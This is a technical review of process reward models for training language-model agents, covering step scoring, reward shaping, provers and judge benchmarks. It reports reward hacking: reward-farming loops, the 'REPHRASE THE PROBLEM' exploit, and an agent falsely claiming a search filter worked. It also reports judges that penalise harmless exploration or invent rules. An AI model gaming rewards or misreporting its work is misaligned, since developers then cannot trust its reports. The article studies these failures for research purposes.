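A step's score can measure whether the step is correct, how likely the agent is to succeed after taking it (Q), or how much the step changed that likelihood (the advantage, A). Xi and colleagues call Q *promise* and A *progress*. The advantage is Q minus V, the likelihood of success before the step. When a PRM compares two actions in the same state, V is the same for both, so Q and A always give the same ranking. Q and A can rank differently when a training method compares steps from different states or adds up the scores of a whole attempt.

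### Correctness

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal et al., 2024) argues that a step's score should not measure correctness, even in mathematics, where one wrong line can invalidate everything after it. This is because the developer ultimately wants right answers, and a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find them.

Xi and colleagues object that an agent's actions, such as opening an empty drawer, are not clearly correct or incorrect. Labelling them helpful or neutral instead requires judging whether they brought the agent closer to its goal, so a "correctness" score for agents tends to become an informal estimate of progress.

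Unlike Q and A, correctness can be used to penalise a step that makes success more likely. Suppose an agent finds the answer to its task in a file it has no permission to read. Opening the file raises the chance of success, so Q and A both reward it, but a judge that applies rules could mark it as wrong. Such a judge changes which policy is best, which is what the developer wants in this case.

### Promise and progress

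Xi and colleagues argue for scoring progress with the example of a web agent that has to log in before it can post a comment. Opening the login page takes the agent away from the comment box. The example seems to be a better argument against scoring how close the agent looks to its goal than for scoring progress. If the policy usually logs in and comes back, opening the login page raises Q, so promise and progress both reward it.

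To see the difference, suppose the household agent from earlier has a 0.4 chance of success when the mug is on the countertop and a 0.6 chance when the agent is holding it. The agent picks up the mug, puts it down, and repeats.

| Step | Chance of success afterwards (Q) | Change (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the mug | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Put it back | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| **Total for one cycle** | **1.0** | **0** |

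If the reward is Q, each cycle earns 1.0. In the successful attempt described earlier, the agent takes the mug on move 4 of a possible 30. It could then use the remaining moves for 13 cycles, earning 13.0. Finishing the chore takes seven moves, each scoring at most 1, so it earns at most 7.0, or 8.0 with the outcome reward, which is still less than cycling earns. If the reward is the change in Q, the cycles earn nothing.

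The example assumes the scores stay fixed. An accurate Q would fall as the agent ran out of moves, and also if the policy learned to repeat the cycle forever, because that policy never finishes the chore. But a PRM trained on an earlier policy's attempts would keep giving 0.6 and 0.4.

The problem comes from adding up the scores, so it doesn't affect every method that uses Q. Choudhury's AgentPRM ranks pairs of responses to the same state, where Q and A give the same ranking. The choice of score matters more in Shao and colleagues' version of GRPO, which sums the normalised scores of all later steps.

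### Potential-based shaping

Researchers had met this problem long before language models. In 1998, as *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. With a PRM that rewarded progress but ignored setbacks, an agent would likewise earn 0.2 for each cycle with the mug.

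Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. A developer chooses any function Φ, called a *potential*, that gives a number to each state. The extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ is then

F(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem is that a policy is optimal with the extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. The potential can be anything, including a poor estimate of the chance of success.

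The proof depends on the terms cancelling, or *telescoping*. Without discounting, the extra rewards for an attempt that passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*_T add up to

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*_T₋₁)] = Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If Φ is 0 at the end of every attempt, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), whatever the agent does along the way. From any state *s*, the remaining extra rewards likewise sum to −Φ(*s*) for every action, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. As Klassen points out, this holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

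When the potential is a PRM's estimate of success, its value at the end of the attempt should be either 0 or the actual outcome. If the developer leaves the PRM's own estimate in place, an attempt that starts at 0.4 and runs out of moves at 0.9 earns 0.5 without completing the task. F should also include the discount factor γ. If the developer leaves it out but still discounts later rewards, then with γ = 0.99 each cycle with the mug earns about 0.2 − 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.002, a small reward for doing nothing. With γ in F, the cycle loses about 0.008.

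Apart from rescaling the original reward, this is the only form of extra reward that is safe in every environment, though others may be safe in a particular one. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the more general condition for language-model agents, which is that every action that has or ties for the highest total step reward must also be best for the outcome.

Shaping is useful because it can change how fast a policy learns. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several reinforcement learning algorithms, adding potential-based rewards produces the same updates as adding the potential Φ to the learner's initial Q estimates. How much the potential helps therefore depends on how much information it contains that the learner would otherwise have to discover.

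### Whose progress?

Q and A depend on which policy finishes the task, and Setlur and colleagues argue that this should not be the policy in training. They use a separate policy, the *prover*, and score a step by how much it changes the prover's chance of reaching the right answer. They add this to the outcome reward, so the effective score of a step is

Q^π(*s*,*a*) + α A^μ(*s*,*a*)

where π is the policy in training, μ is the prover and α sets the weight of the step reward.

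The policy should not be its own prover, because this would have the same effect as training on the outcome reward alone with a higher learning rate. The *policy gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the model raises its expected reward fastest. As with GRPO's baseline, adding the same number to the score of every action in a state doesn't change this direction, because the policy can't make every action more likely at once. Q^π and A^π differ by such a number, V^π. When μ = π, the effective score therefore has the same gradient as (1 + α)Q^π, which points in the same direction as the gradient from the outcome reward alone.

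This equivalence holds for exact advantages and the average update. With a limited number of attempts, a good estimate of the policy's own advantage can still reduce noise, which was the original argument for step scores. In 2024, Kazemnejad and colleagues used such estimates, computed from fresh rollouts. Setlur and colleagues describe that method as a special case of theirs and argue that a suitable separate prover yields much larger gains.

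The prover's strength also matters. A policy might succeed 10% of the time after a good step and 5% after a poor one. A *best-of-K* prover makes K attempts with that policy after the step and succeeds if any of them does, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − Q)^K, where Q is the policy's chance of success on one attempt.

| Prover | Success after good step | Success after poor step | Difference |
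|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| Best of 4 | 34% | 19% | 16 points |
| Best of 16 | 81% | 56% | 25 points |
| Best of 100 | 99.997% | 99.4% | 0.6 points |

The best-of-100 prover is strong enough to succeed nearly every time after either step, so its success rate hardly distinguishes them. A very weak prover's success rate hardly distinguishes them either, because it nearly always fails.

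The argument against strong provers is less convincing for agents than for mathematics, because even a perfect prover can't undo an agent's irreversible mistakes. Its chance of success would stay at 1 after any step it could recover from and drop to 0 after an irreversible mistake. Scores based on that chance would therefore identify irreversible mistakes exactly, though they would be little help with ordinary steps.

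Setlur and colleagues also offer a theorem about which provers help. It puts the improvement from one small update at no less than roughly

η × average over states of [variance of A^μ + average of A^μ × A^π]

where η is the learning rate, and the variance and the second average are over the policy's own actions. On this account, a good prover distinguishes strongly between the policy's actions and does not disagree too much with the policy's own advantages.

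The published proof doesn't establish this, because a sign flips partway through. Working out the effect of a small update directly, with α = 1, gives

η × average over states of [variance of A^π + average of A^μ × A^π]

The outcome reward alone gives an improvement equal to the variance of A^π, so the other term is the prover's immediate contribution. That term is large only if the prover scores actions differently and favours those that give the policy itself a better chance of success. In the table, the best-of-16 prover would contribute about five times as much as the outcome reward. A prover may also help later by leading the policy to states where it can learn something new, but neither formula measures this.

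In a toy experiment, Setlur and colleagues trained a small network to write a string of tokens containing a hidden sequence, with a reward only if the whole sequence appeared. Outcome rewards alone were ineffective. With a moderately strong prover, the network reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations, while much weaker or stronger provers barely helped. But each prover was programmed to favour the next correct token of the hidden sequence, so its scores contained information about the answer that a network trained on outcomes had to discover by trial and error.

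The main experiments trained Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on MATH problems. The paper reports accuracy more than 6% higher than with outcome rewards alone and 5 to 6 times the sample efficiency. This was notable in 2024 because earlier attempts to train on automatically labelled step rewards had gained only 1 to 2%. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies, even though they overtook it within a few updates.

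The efficiency figure compares training iterations, so it leaves out the rollouts used to train the PRM. For each policy, Setlur and colleagues collected values for more than 300,000 partial solutions and describe using 20 rollouts for each, or about six million in total. The reinforcement learning run for the smaller model used about 320,000 attempts (10,000 iterations with a batch size of 32). The PRM could still be worth training if a developer reused it many times, but total data use did not fall to a fifth once the PRM's rollouts are included.

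They also tried rewarding the prover's Q instead of its advantage, A. The policy learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", a step that changes nothing but scores highly whenever the prover is likely to succeed anyway. Q and A differ only by a constant in each state, so in theory they should give the same update here. But training uses only a sample of actions, and a positive score makes whichever ones were sampled more likely. Subtracting V removes the part of the score that doesn't depend on the step.

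### Is step-level feedback necessary?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain assumptions, seeing a reward for every step instead of just the total has only a limited effect on how much data a learner needs.

Their method starts with a fixed set of *n* attempts, each with a total reward. It looks for a function that gives every step a reward, such that the rewards of each attempt add up to its total as closely as possible. The learner then treats these fitted rewards as if it had observed them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most a constant times

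*H*^(3/2) × √[*C* × log(|R|/δ) / *n*]

Here *H* is the number of steps, called the *horizon*, and |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration. *C*, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the new policy takes that action in that state and how often the policy that collected the data did.

A fitted function could overrate the first half of every attempt, underrate the second half by the same amount, and still get the totals right. Jia and colleagues prove that errors that always cancel in this way don't affect the value of a policy that passes through the same states. Their proof uses the fact that many attempts pass through the same state. If different routes lead to the state where the agent holds a hot mug, and different routes lead on from it, errors that vary between routes will show up in the totals, so only errors that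 always cancel can remain.

Learning from step rewards depends on the same coverage ratio, so outcome data is no harder to learn from "up to polynomial factors in the horizon", but those factors can be large. To keep the error bound constant, the number of attempts *n* has to grow with the cube of the number of steps *H*, so doubling the steps takes eight times as many attempts. For a 30-step task, *H*³ is 27,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a real agent may need far less data, but the theorem does not show that outcome and step feedback are equally efficient in practice.

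The coverage assumption rules out more cases. Jia and colleagues note that when a language model's state is all the text so far, covering every state means covering every complete attempt. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of the 30 actions in some attempt, *C* is at least 2³⁰, or about a billion. Step rewards have the same problem, so the two kinds of feedback remain comparable, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful for either. The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the data is collected in advance.

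When the learner collects its own data, outcome rewards can be much worse than step rewards. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found that outcome rewards are still almost as good under a similar coverage condition. But they also constructed a family of two-step problems, with rewards that depend on *d* parameters, where the number of attempts needed grows with *d*² for a learner that sees each step's reward and exponentially with *d* for one that sees only the total.

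### Advantages are safe, but Q can mislead

Jia and colleagues' other main result is about what to use as a step reward. Write J(π) for the expected outcome of policy π. If the step reward is the exact advantage of any fixed policy μ, then

expected total step reward of π = J(π) − J(μ)

J(μ) doesn't depend on π, so the policy with the highest step reward is also the one with the best outcomes. When actions have predictable results, this is potential-based shaping with V^μ as the potential. The equation also holds when results are random, because the advantage averages over them.

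This is consistent with Setlur and colleagues' view that the prover must be chosen with care. Any prover gives the same best policy, but some help the policy reach it sooner.

The result requires accurate advantages. If the PRM's typical (root-mean-square) error is ε, the final policy can fall short of the best by up to 2*H*√*C* × ε, plus any shortfall from imperfect training. Because *C* is at least 1, an error of only 0.01 over *H* = 30 steps allows a loss of at least 0.6, on a scale where 0 is certain failure and 1 is certain success.

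Q can mislead even without errors or loops. Jia and colleagues' counterexample has two steps, which we can describe as choosing a tool and then how to use it. Tool B earns 1 if used well and 0 if used badly. Tool C earns 2/3 if used well and 1/2 if used badly. The current policy chooses B, and would use either tool badly. The table shows the totals for a policy that uses its chosen tool well, with scores based on the current policy.

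| Choice | True reward | Total Q | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool B, used well | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Tool C, used well | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

With Q as the reward, the learner prefers tool C and loses 1/3. The total counts C's expected 1/2 twice, once when the agent chooses the tool and again when it uses it. The advantage counts only the additional 1/6 at the second step.

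A method that compares actions within a state, like Choudhury's, would also choose C at first, whether it used Q or A, because the current policy gets nothing from B. But the policy would learn to use B well if it still tried B sometimes. Once the developer had retrained the PRM on the new policy's attempts, B would score 1 and C would score 2/3, and the policy would switch to B. Q therefore works in such a method partly because the developer refreshes the scores after each round.

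### What a learned judge can add

Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical gap between step and outcome feedback probably comes from limitations in the algorithms. PRMs could still help a lot, because developers have to train agents with the algorithms they have, including GRPO, which gets no learning signal from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward.

The comparison also leaves out most of what developers mean by a PRM. It defines process supervision as seeing the true reward of each step. If a task gives a reward only at the end, the true reward of every earlier step is 0, and seeing those zeros adds no information beyond the outcome. A language model that judges steps can instead use knowledge from its own training, for example to recognise that a command will delete the wrong directory. The agent might need many failed attempts to acquire that knowledge.

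Setlur and colleagues' equivalence is similarly limited because it covers only the policy's own exact advantage. A PRM that uses information from other tasks, human labels or a stronger model gives a different score, which can change the direction of the policy update. By Wiewiora's result, using a potential built from that information is like starting with better estimates of Q.

Outside knowledge can also be wrong. Using the judge's score as a potential keeps its errors from changing which policy is best, because Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem holds for any function of the state, however inaccurate. But a misleading potential can still slow training so much that the agent never learns that policy.

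## How accurately do models judge an agent's steps?

Researchers test a judge by collecting agents' attempts, having people label the steps, and counting how often the judge gives the same labels. The judge can be a trained PRM or a general language model prompted to score steps. The best judges now agree with the human labels on about four in five steps, but this figure depends heavily on what the labels mean and how rare mistakes are in the data.

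### Labelling every step

In AgentProcessBench, a step is one message from the agent, including any tool calls. Two experts independently labelled the steps in each attempt as helpful, neutral or wrong. Fan and colleagues report that the experts agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's κ of 0.767, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts could see labels from three language models as they worked, which might have influenced them. When a separate group relabelled 100 attempts without seeing those labels, its labels matched the originals on 84% of steps.

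Of the 20 judges tested, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning turned on did best, judging 81.6% of steps correctly. The median was about 67%. A little over 60% of the steps are helpful, so a judge that called every step helpful would have beaten about eight of the 20.

Finding the first wrong step, or recognising that there is none, is harder. The best judge got this right for 65.8% of the agents' attempts, and the median judge for about 49%. On the longest quarter of attempts, the judges' step accuracy was 4 to 13 points lower and their first-error accuracy was 11 to 22 points lower.

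### Choosing between actions

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons instead of absolute labels. Each of its 984 test items contains the history of an attempt, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one, and the judge has to pick the correct action. The correct actions came from reference solutions or from a language model that located the first mistake in a failed attempt and proposed a fix. Three language models then voted on whether the action marked correct was better, and people checked some of the split votes. On a sample of 100 items, people agreed with the models 96% of the time.

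The 17 judges had a median accuracy of 54%, barely better than guessing. PRMs built for mathematics or web browsing scored between 49% and 53%. The best judge was ToolPRM-GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained on other items from two of the four sources, BFCL and ToolSandbox.

| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |
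| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |

ToolPRM-GRPO's lead comes entirely from BFCL. Without it, the two general models average about 85% and ToolPRM-GRPO averages 76%. On BFCL, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku chose the action labelled wrong more often than not, even though they were two of the three models that voted on the labels. Either some BFCL labels are bad or the models' answers depend on how the question is worded. The overall ranking is weak evidence until someone finds out which.

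A judge's benchmark score does seem to predict how well it selects among candidates at run time. Li and colleagues used different judges to choose among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL, and judges with higher benchmark scores improved the agent more. Judges that scored below 50% often made the agent worse.

In *Web-Shepherd*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) trained a judge for web agents on human demonstrations of 851 tasks. At each step, other models proposed alternatives to the expert's action, and simple rules removed alternatives that might also have worked. The paper reports 40,000 preference pairs, but its detailed count of 9,473 expert actions and 30,960 rejected ones makes about 31,000 pairs. The judge, also called Web-Shepherd, first writes a checklist of subgoals. It then estimates the probability that each item is done or in progress, counts "in progress" as half, and averages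 over the checklist.

The accompanying test, WebRewardBench, has 776 steps from 220 tasks. At each step, the judge must rate one expert's action above four rejected ones, so guessing would score 20%. The authors checked by hand that the rejected actions were wrong. With a reference checklist, the 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd chose the expert's action on 80% to 96% of steps, depending on the set of websites, and GPT-4o did so on 47% to 54%. Web-Shepherd may have had an advantage because some of the same models supplied the rejected actions in both training and testing. But when it chose among five candidate actions from GPT-4o-mini, a live agent's success rate on 165 web tasks also rose, from 23.6% to 34.5%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate was 24.2%.

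### Newer judges and computer use

Agents that operate a whole desktop produce much longer attempts. For *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 67,000 human labels on 305 desktop tasks, each divided into subgoals that the agent must complete in order. Annotators recorded which subgoal each step targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Pairs of annotators agreed closely, with κ between 0.85 and 0.99.

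The judges were three sizes of GPT-5.6, because other models failed on requests containing hundreds of screenshots. The table gives macro-F1, which weights "yes" and "no" answers equally even when one is rare. A judge that always gave the same answer could score at most 50 on a yes-or-no question.

| Question about the step | GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest) | GPT-5.6 Sol (largest) | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
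| Which subgoal does it target? | 97.7 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 58.9 | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 52.8 | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 93.3 | 94.3 | 97.6 |

Both models were almost as good as people at recognising a completed subgoal, which is often visible on the screen. They were much worse at recognising progress, which is the closest of the four questions to the advantage. This is a problem for developers because the case for rewarding the advantage depends on being able to estimate it. Rewarding completed subgoals would give fewer but more reliable scores per attempt.

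Training may need scores for thousands of attempts, so cost matters too. With maximum reasoning, Sol cost about 80 cents per task and Luna about 5 cents. At those prices, judging 10,000 attempts would cost about $8,000 with Sol or $500 with Luna, but Luna's judgements of progress are nearly useless.

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled all 5,634 steps of 278 computer-use attempts as correct or wrong. One annotator checked every label twice, and two people reviewed 51 labels that an AI audit had flagged. Only about 500 steps were wrong, so a judge that approved every step would be right about 91% of the time without finding any mistakes. Wan and colleagues therefore scored judges only on how well they identified wrong steps. The best judge found 43% of them, and 49% of the steps it flagged were wrong. The attempts were unusually hard, because the researchers kept only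 those for which an earlier version of their own judge gave uncertain verdicts on the outcome.

### Judging whole attempts

Judging only the final result is not easy either. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts review 1,302 attempts by web agents. When two experts judged the same attempt, they agreed 89.3% of the time on whether it had succeeded. None of the 12 language-model judges had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each judge passed had failed. A later judge, Wan and colleagues' SeekJudge-9B, reached 74% precision on the same benchmark and recognised 79% of the successes.

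The programs that normally check these web tasks had a precision of 84% but recognised only 56% of the successes. For example, one program rejected a correct answer because the agent had written a full sentence instead of just the name of a park. So an outcome reward can also be wrong quite often, even when a program assigns it.

### What judges get wrong

In AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues found that the strongest proprietary and open-weight judges both called too many steps helpful. Neutral steps were the hardest to classify, and the judges usually mistook them for helpful ones.

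An action can also look right but be impossible to carry out. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to copy some files into a backup folder. The wrong action gives the copy tool the files' full paths, which matches the request, but the tool works only on files in the current folder, so the agent has to change folders first. To spot the mistake, a judge has to apply the tool's rules as well as understand the request.

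Judges also reject harmless exploration. Kim and colleagues list this among Web-Shepherd's most frequent errors. In their example, it gave a low score for scrolling down a page when the next screen would have shown the information the agent needed. Fan and colleagues describe judges that reject sound steps for breaking rules that don't exist. If our household agent lost reward each time it opened an empty drawer, it might learn to stop looking for the mug.

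GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake and judged too few subgoals impossible. In OSWorld-Pro, 15.3% of the human feasibility labels were "not feasible". Sol gave that label 9.7% of the time without reasoning and 5.1% with maximum reasoning, so reasoning widened the gap from the human labels. A judge like this could reward an agent for continuing to look for a menu option that doesn't exist.

Under Fan and colleagues' rule, a mistake carries over to the steps that depend on it, so a judge that misses the first mistake may mislabel everything that follows. The rule helps only if the judge is good at finding the mistake. When Fan and colleagues used judges to choose among eight attempts at web-research tasks, dropping the rule cut the success rate from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode. Without reasoning, the same model did slightly better when it ignored the rule, perhaps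 because its false alarms no longer spread to later steps.

Judges are especially poor at noticing side effects. Lù and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with four kinds of input, and only about 7% of the attempts it flagged for side effects had any. It also missed 24% to 68% of the real cases.

Some violations are invisible in the final result. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent and inserted one fault into each, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the final reply to the customer stayed the same. A 14-billion-parameter judge given only the request and the reply flagged many of these 200 runs, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When given the whole record and prompted to check each step, the judge caught all 200 and raised no false alarms on 100 correct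 runs.

The same judge caught only 9 of 50 cases in which the agent added an invented promise to its reply. An 8-billion-parameter judge flagged every correct run. The test is small and uses older models in a setting with clear written rules, so the perfect score is unlikely to carry over to messier tasks. Still, it shows that a step judge can catch procedural violations that no judge could find from the reply alone.

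An agent's commentary can also mislead a judge. In one case from Lù and colleagues, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the attempt. This is particularly worrying in training, because the policy being trained writes the commentary and could be rewarded for false claims.

### How errors add up

Suppose a judge is right on 90% of steps and its errors are independent. The chance that it judges every step of a 30-step attempt correctly is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. On average, it gets three steps wrong. To have an even chance of getting all 30 right, it would need to be right on 97.7% of steps.

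WebRewardBench shows the same effect in shorter attempts, which average about 3.5 steps. On websites from unfamiliar domains, the 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd was right on 85.9% of steps. If its errors were independent, it would be right on every step in about 0.859^3.5 = 59% of attempts, and the actual figure was 61%. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 10%, and the actual figure was 12%. Errors probably cluster more in longer attempts, since one missed mistake can affect many later labels.

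False alarms are a bigger problem when mistakes are rare. If a 30-step attempt contains one mistake, the 90% judge will flag it 90% of the time, but it will also flag about three of the 29 good steps, so fewer than one flag in four will be correct. A developer who discarded every attempt with a flagged step would throw away 96% of the flawless attempts.

The judge's errors do less harm when the policy trains on the individual scores, because it learns from averages over many attempts. Suppose one of two actions is good and the other is bad, and the judge gives 1 to an action it rates good and 0 to one it rates bad. If it is right 90% of the time, the good action averages 0.9 and the bad one 0.1. The errors shrink the gap from 1 to 0.8, but the good action still has the higher average.

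Even a judge that is right 60% of the time would give averages of 0.6 and 0.4, though telling them apart would take more data. The gap reaches three standard errors after about three judgements of each action with the 90% judge and about 108 with the 60% judge.

This works only if the errors don't systematically favour some actions over others. Equal leniency towards every action in a state would do no harm, since it works like a baseline. But the 14-billion-parameter judge missed three of the four invented promises in Mohammadi's test 41 times out of 42. Training a policy with that judge would do almost nothing to discourage such promises, and more data wouldn't help. Many of the errors above are biases of this kind. If the judge and the agent are copies of the same model, they may also share mistakes, which averaging can't remove either.

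### Why a benchmark score may not last

A benchmark measures a judge's accuracy on existing attempts, mostly by agents that never trained against that judge. Suppose a judge always approves false claims of success, and agents make such claims in one step out of 1,000. This flaw lowers the judge's measured accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if these claims score better than honest work, training against the judge will make them more common, and the judge's accuracy will fall.

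Wan and colleagues' experiments show that a benchmark may reveal little about how accurately a model judges an agent. They compared two existing judges of whole attempts, CUAJudge and OS-Themis. CUAJudge scored higher on all three benchmarks of fixed attempts, including an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 62.6 against 53.6 on AgentRewardBench. They then used each judge as the reward for training agents in three desktop applications, and used programs to check the attempts it judged.

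| Judge used as the reward | Rise in attempts passed by the judge | Rise in attempts passed by the program |
|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points |

The programs confirmed about the same improvement under both judges, but CUAJudge scored its agents' improvement 25 points higher than the programs did. Some of that gap could be real successes that the programs missed, but they would have had to miss far more of them as training went on. To check whether a judge is still accurate, a developer needs new labels on attempts by the policy being trained.

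## Do step rewards train better agents than outcome rewards alone?

In most published tests, agents trained with step rewards beat agents trained by GRPO on final results alone. But methods that make more careful use of final results alone achieve much of the same improvement. Step rewards seem to help most early in training, when the agent rarely succeeds. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models and short tasks.

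### Two early comparisons in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K's school math problems in two ways. In outcome-based training, the model wrote many solutions to each problem and learned from those with the right final answer. In process-based training, it learned to imitate solutions that people had written. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong, as well as the *trace error*, the share of right answers whose solutions had at least one wrong step.

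| How the policy learned | How it chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions, then training with an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
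| Human solutions, then training with a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Outcome-based training got nearly as many answers right, but the reasoning behind those answers was faulty much more often. The trace error rates are rough estimates, because human raters checked only 200 right answers per model and often disagreed. For example, the 12.4% rate falls to 2.1% if both raters must mark an error, and rises to 22.8% if one is enough.

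The last two rows come closest to a test of step rewards. Uesato and colleagues trained with the ORM by drawing 96 full solutions to each problem and teaching the model to imitate the highest-scoring one. They trained with the PRM by drawing 96 candidates for the next step, keeping the highest-scoring one, and repeating this until the solution was complete. The results were almost identical, so the human step labels brought no measurable gain over labels from final answers.

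One reason may be that the PRM had few labels. It was trained on 1,560 solutions, starting from the ORM's parameters. The ORM had also become fairly good at judging steps. Its predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. This surprised Uesato and colleagues, who thought it might be specific to GSM8K.

Agents can also reach right answers in ways that a developer doesn't want. Search-R1 trains a model to use a search engine and rewards only correct final answers. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) reports that Search-R1 improved a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on all seven test sets. But the share of correct answers backed by retrieved evidence fell from 88.3% to 71.8% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several lookups, and from 84.0% to 42.9% on Bamboogle, a similar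 set. The model was increasingly answering from memory, which leaves the user with no source to check the answer against.

Lightman and colleagues found that process supervision was clearly better, but only for choosing among solutions. A fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and a reward model picked one. The PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did slightly better than majority voting but much worse than the PRM, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

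Those two reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, labelled by the large PRM instead of people. Step labels produced better reward models than outcome labels at every amount of data. Outcome labels from the large PRM also worked better than those from checking the final answer, because that check counts a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning.

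Because Lightman and colleagues never trained the model that wrote the solutions, their study doesn't tell us whether rewarding steps produces a better policy.

### DeepSeek's rejection of PRMs

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried PRMs in large-scale reinforcement learning and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the company's first widely used reasoning model, gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the process. The paper reports that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding search, but concludes that their benefits in training were too small to justify the extra computation.

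The first reason is weaker for agents, because each turn is a natural step. The second applies at least as much to agents as to mathematics, because judges are poor at recognising progress in computer-use tasks. The third depends on how the developer uses the scores. DeepSeek's experience is important because of its scale, but the paper describes it in one paragraph and gives no figures. Most of the tasks also had a single answer that a program could check, and outcome rewards work best on such tasks.

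### Learning step rewards during training

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) reports one of the more careful tests on agents. Its method, iStar, builds on the implicit rewards described earlier and trains a PRM alongside the policy without needing step labels.

In each round, the policy makes eight attempts at a task, and the outcome reward sorts them into better and worse ones. The PRM is a second language model. It learns to make the actions in better attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely, compared with the previous version of the policy. The reward for a step is then

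β × log (PRM's probability of the action / previous policy's probability of the action)

With β = 0.05, as in the main experiments, an action gets a reward of 0.035 if the PRM assigns it twice the probability that the previous policy did. The method standardises these rewards across all the steps in the group and adds them to the ordinary outcome advantage. Because the PRM is trained on each new batch of attempts, its scores don't become outdated as the policy changes.

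Liu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with clear outcomes. In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated shopping site for a product that matches an instruction and buys it. In VisualSokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets, and a box in the wrong corner is permanently stuck. They added iStar to RLOO, a method like GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others.

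| Method | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77.4% ± 1.1 | 86.3% ± 0.6 |
| GRPO | 80.1% ± 1.7 | 85.6% ± 2.8 |
| GiGPO | 84.1% ± 3.9 | 85.9% ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% ± 2.8 | 91.7% ± 1.2 |

The figures are averages over three runs. iStar scored 9.1 points higher than RLOO on WebShop and 5.4 points higher on VisualSokoban. On WebShop, it led GRPO by 6.4 points and GiGPO by only 2.4 points, and the lead over GiGPO is well within the variation between runs.

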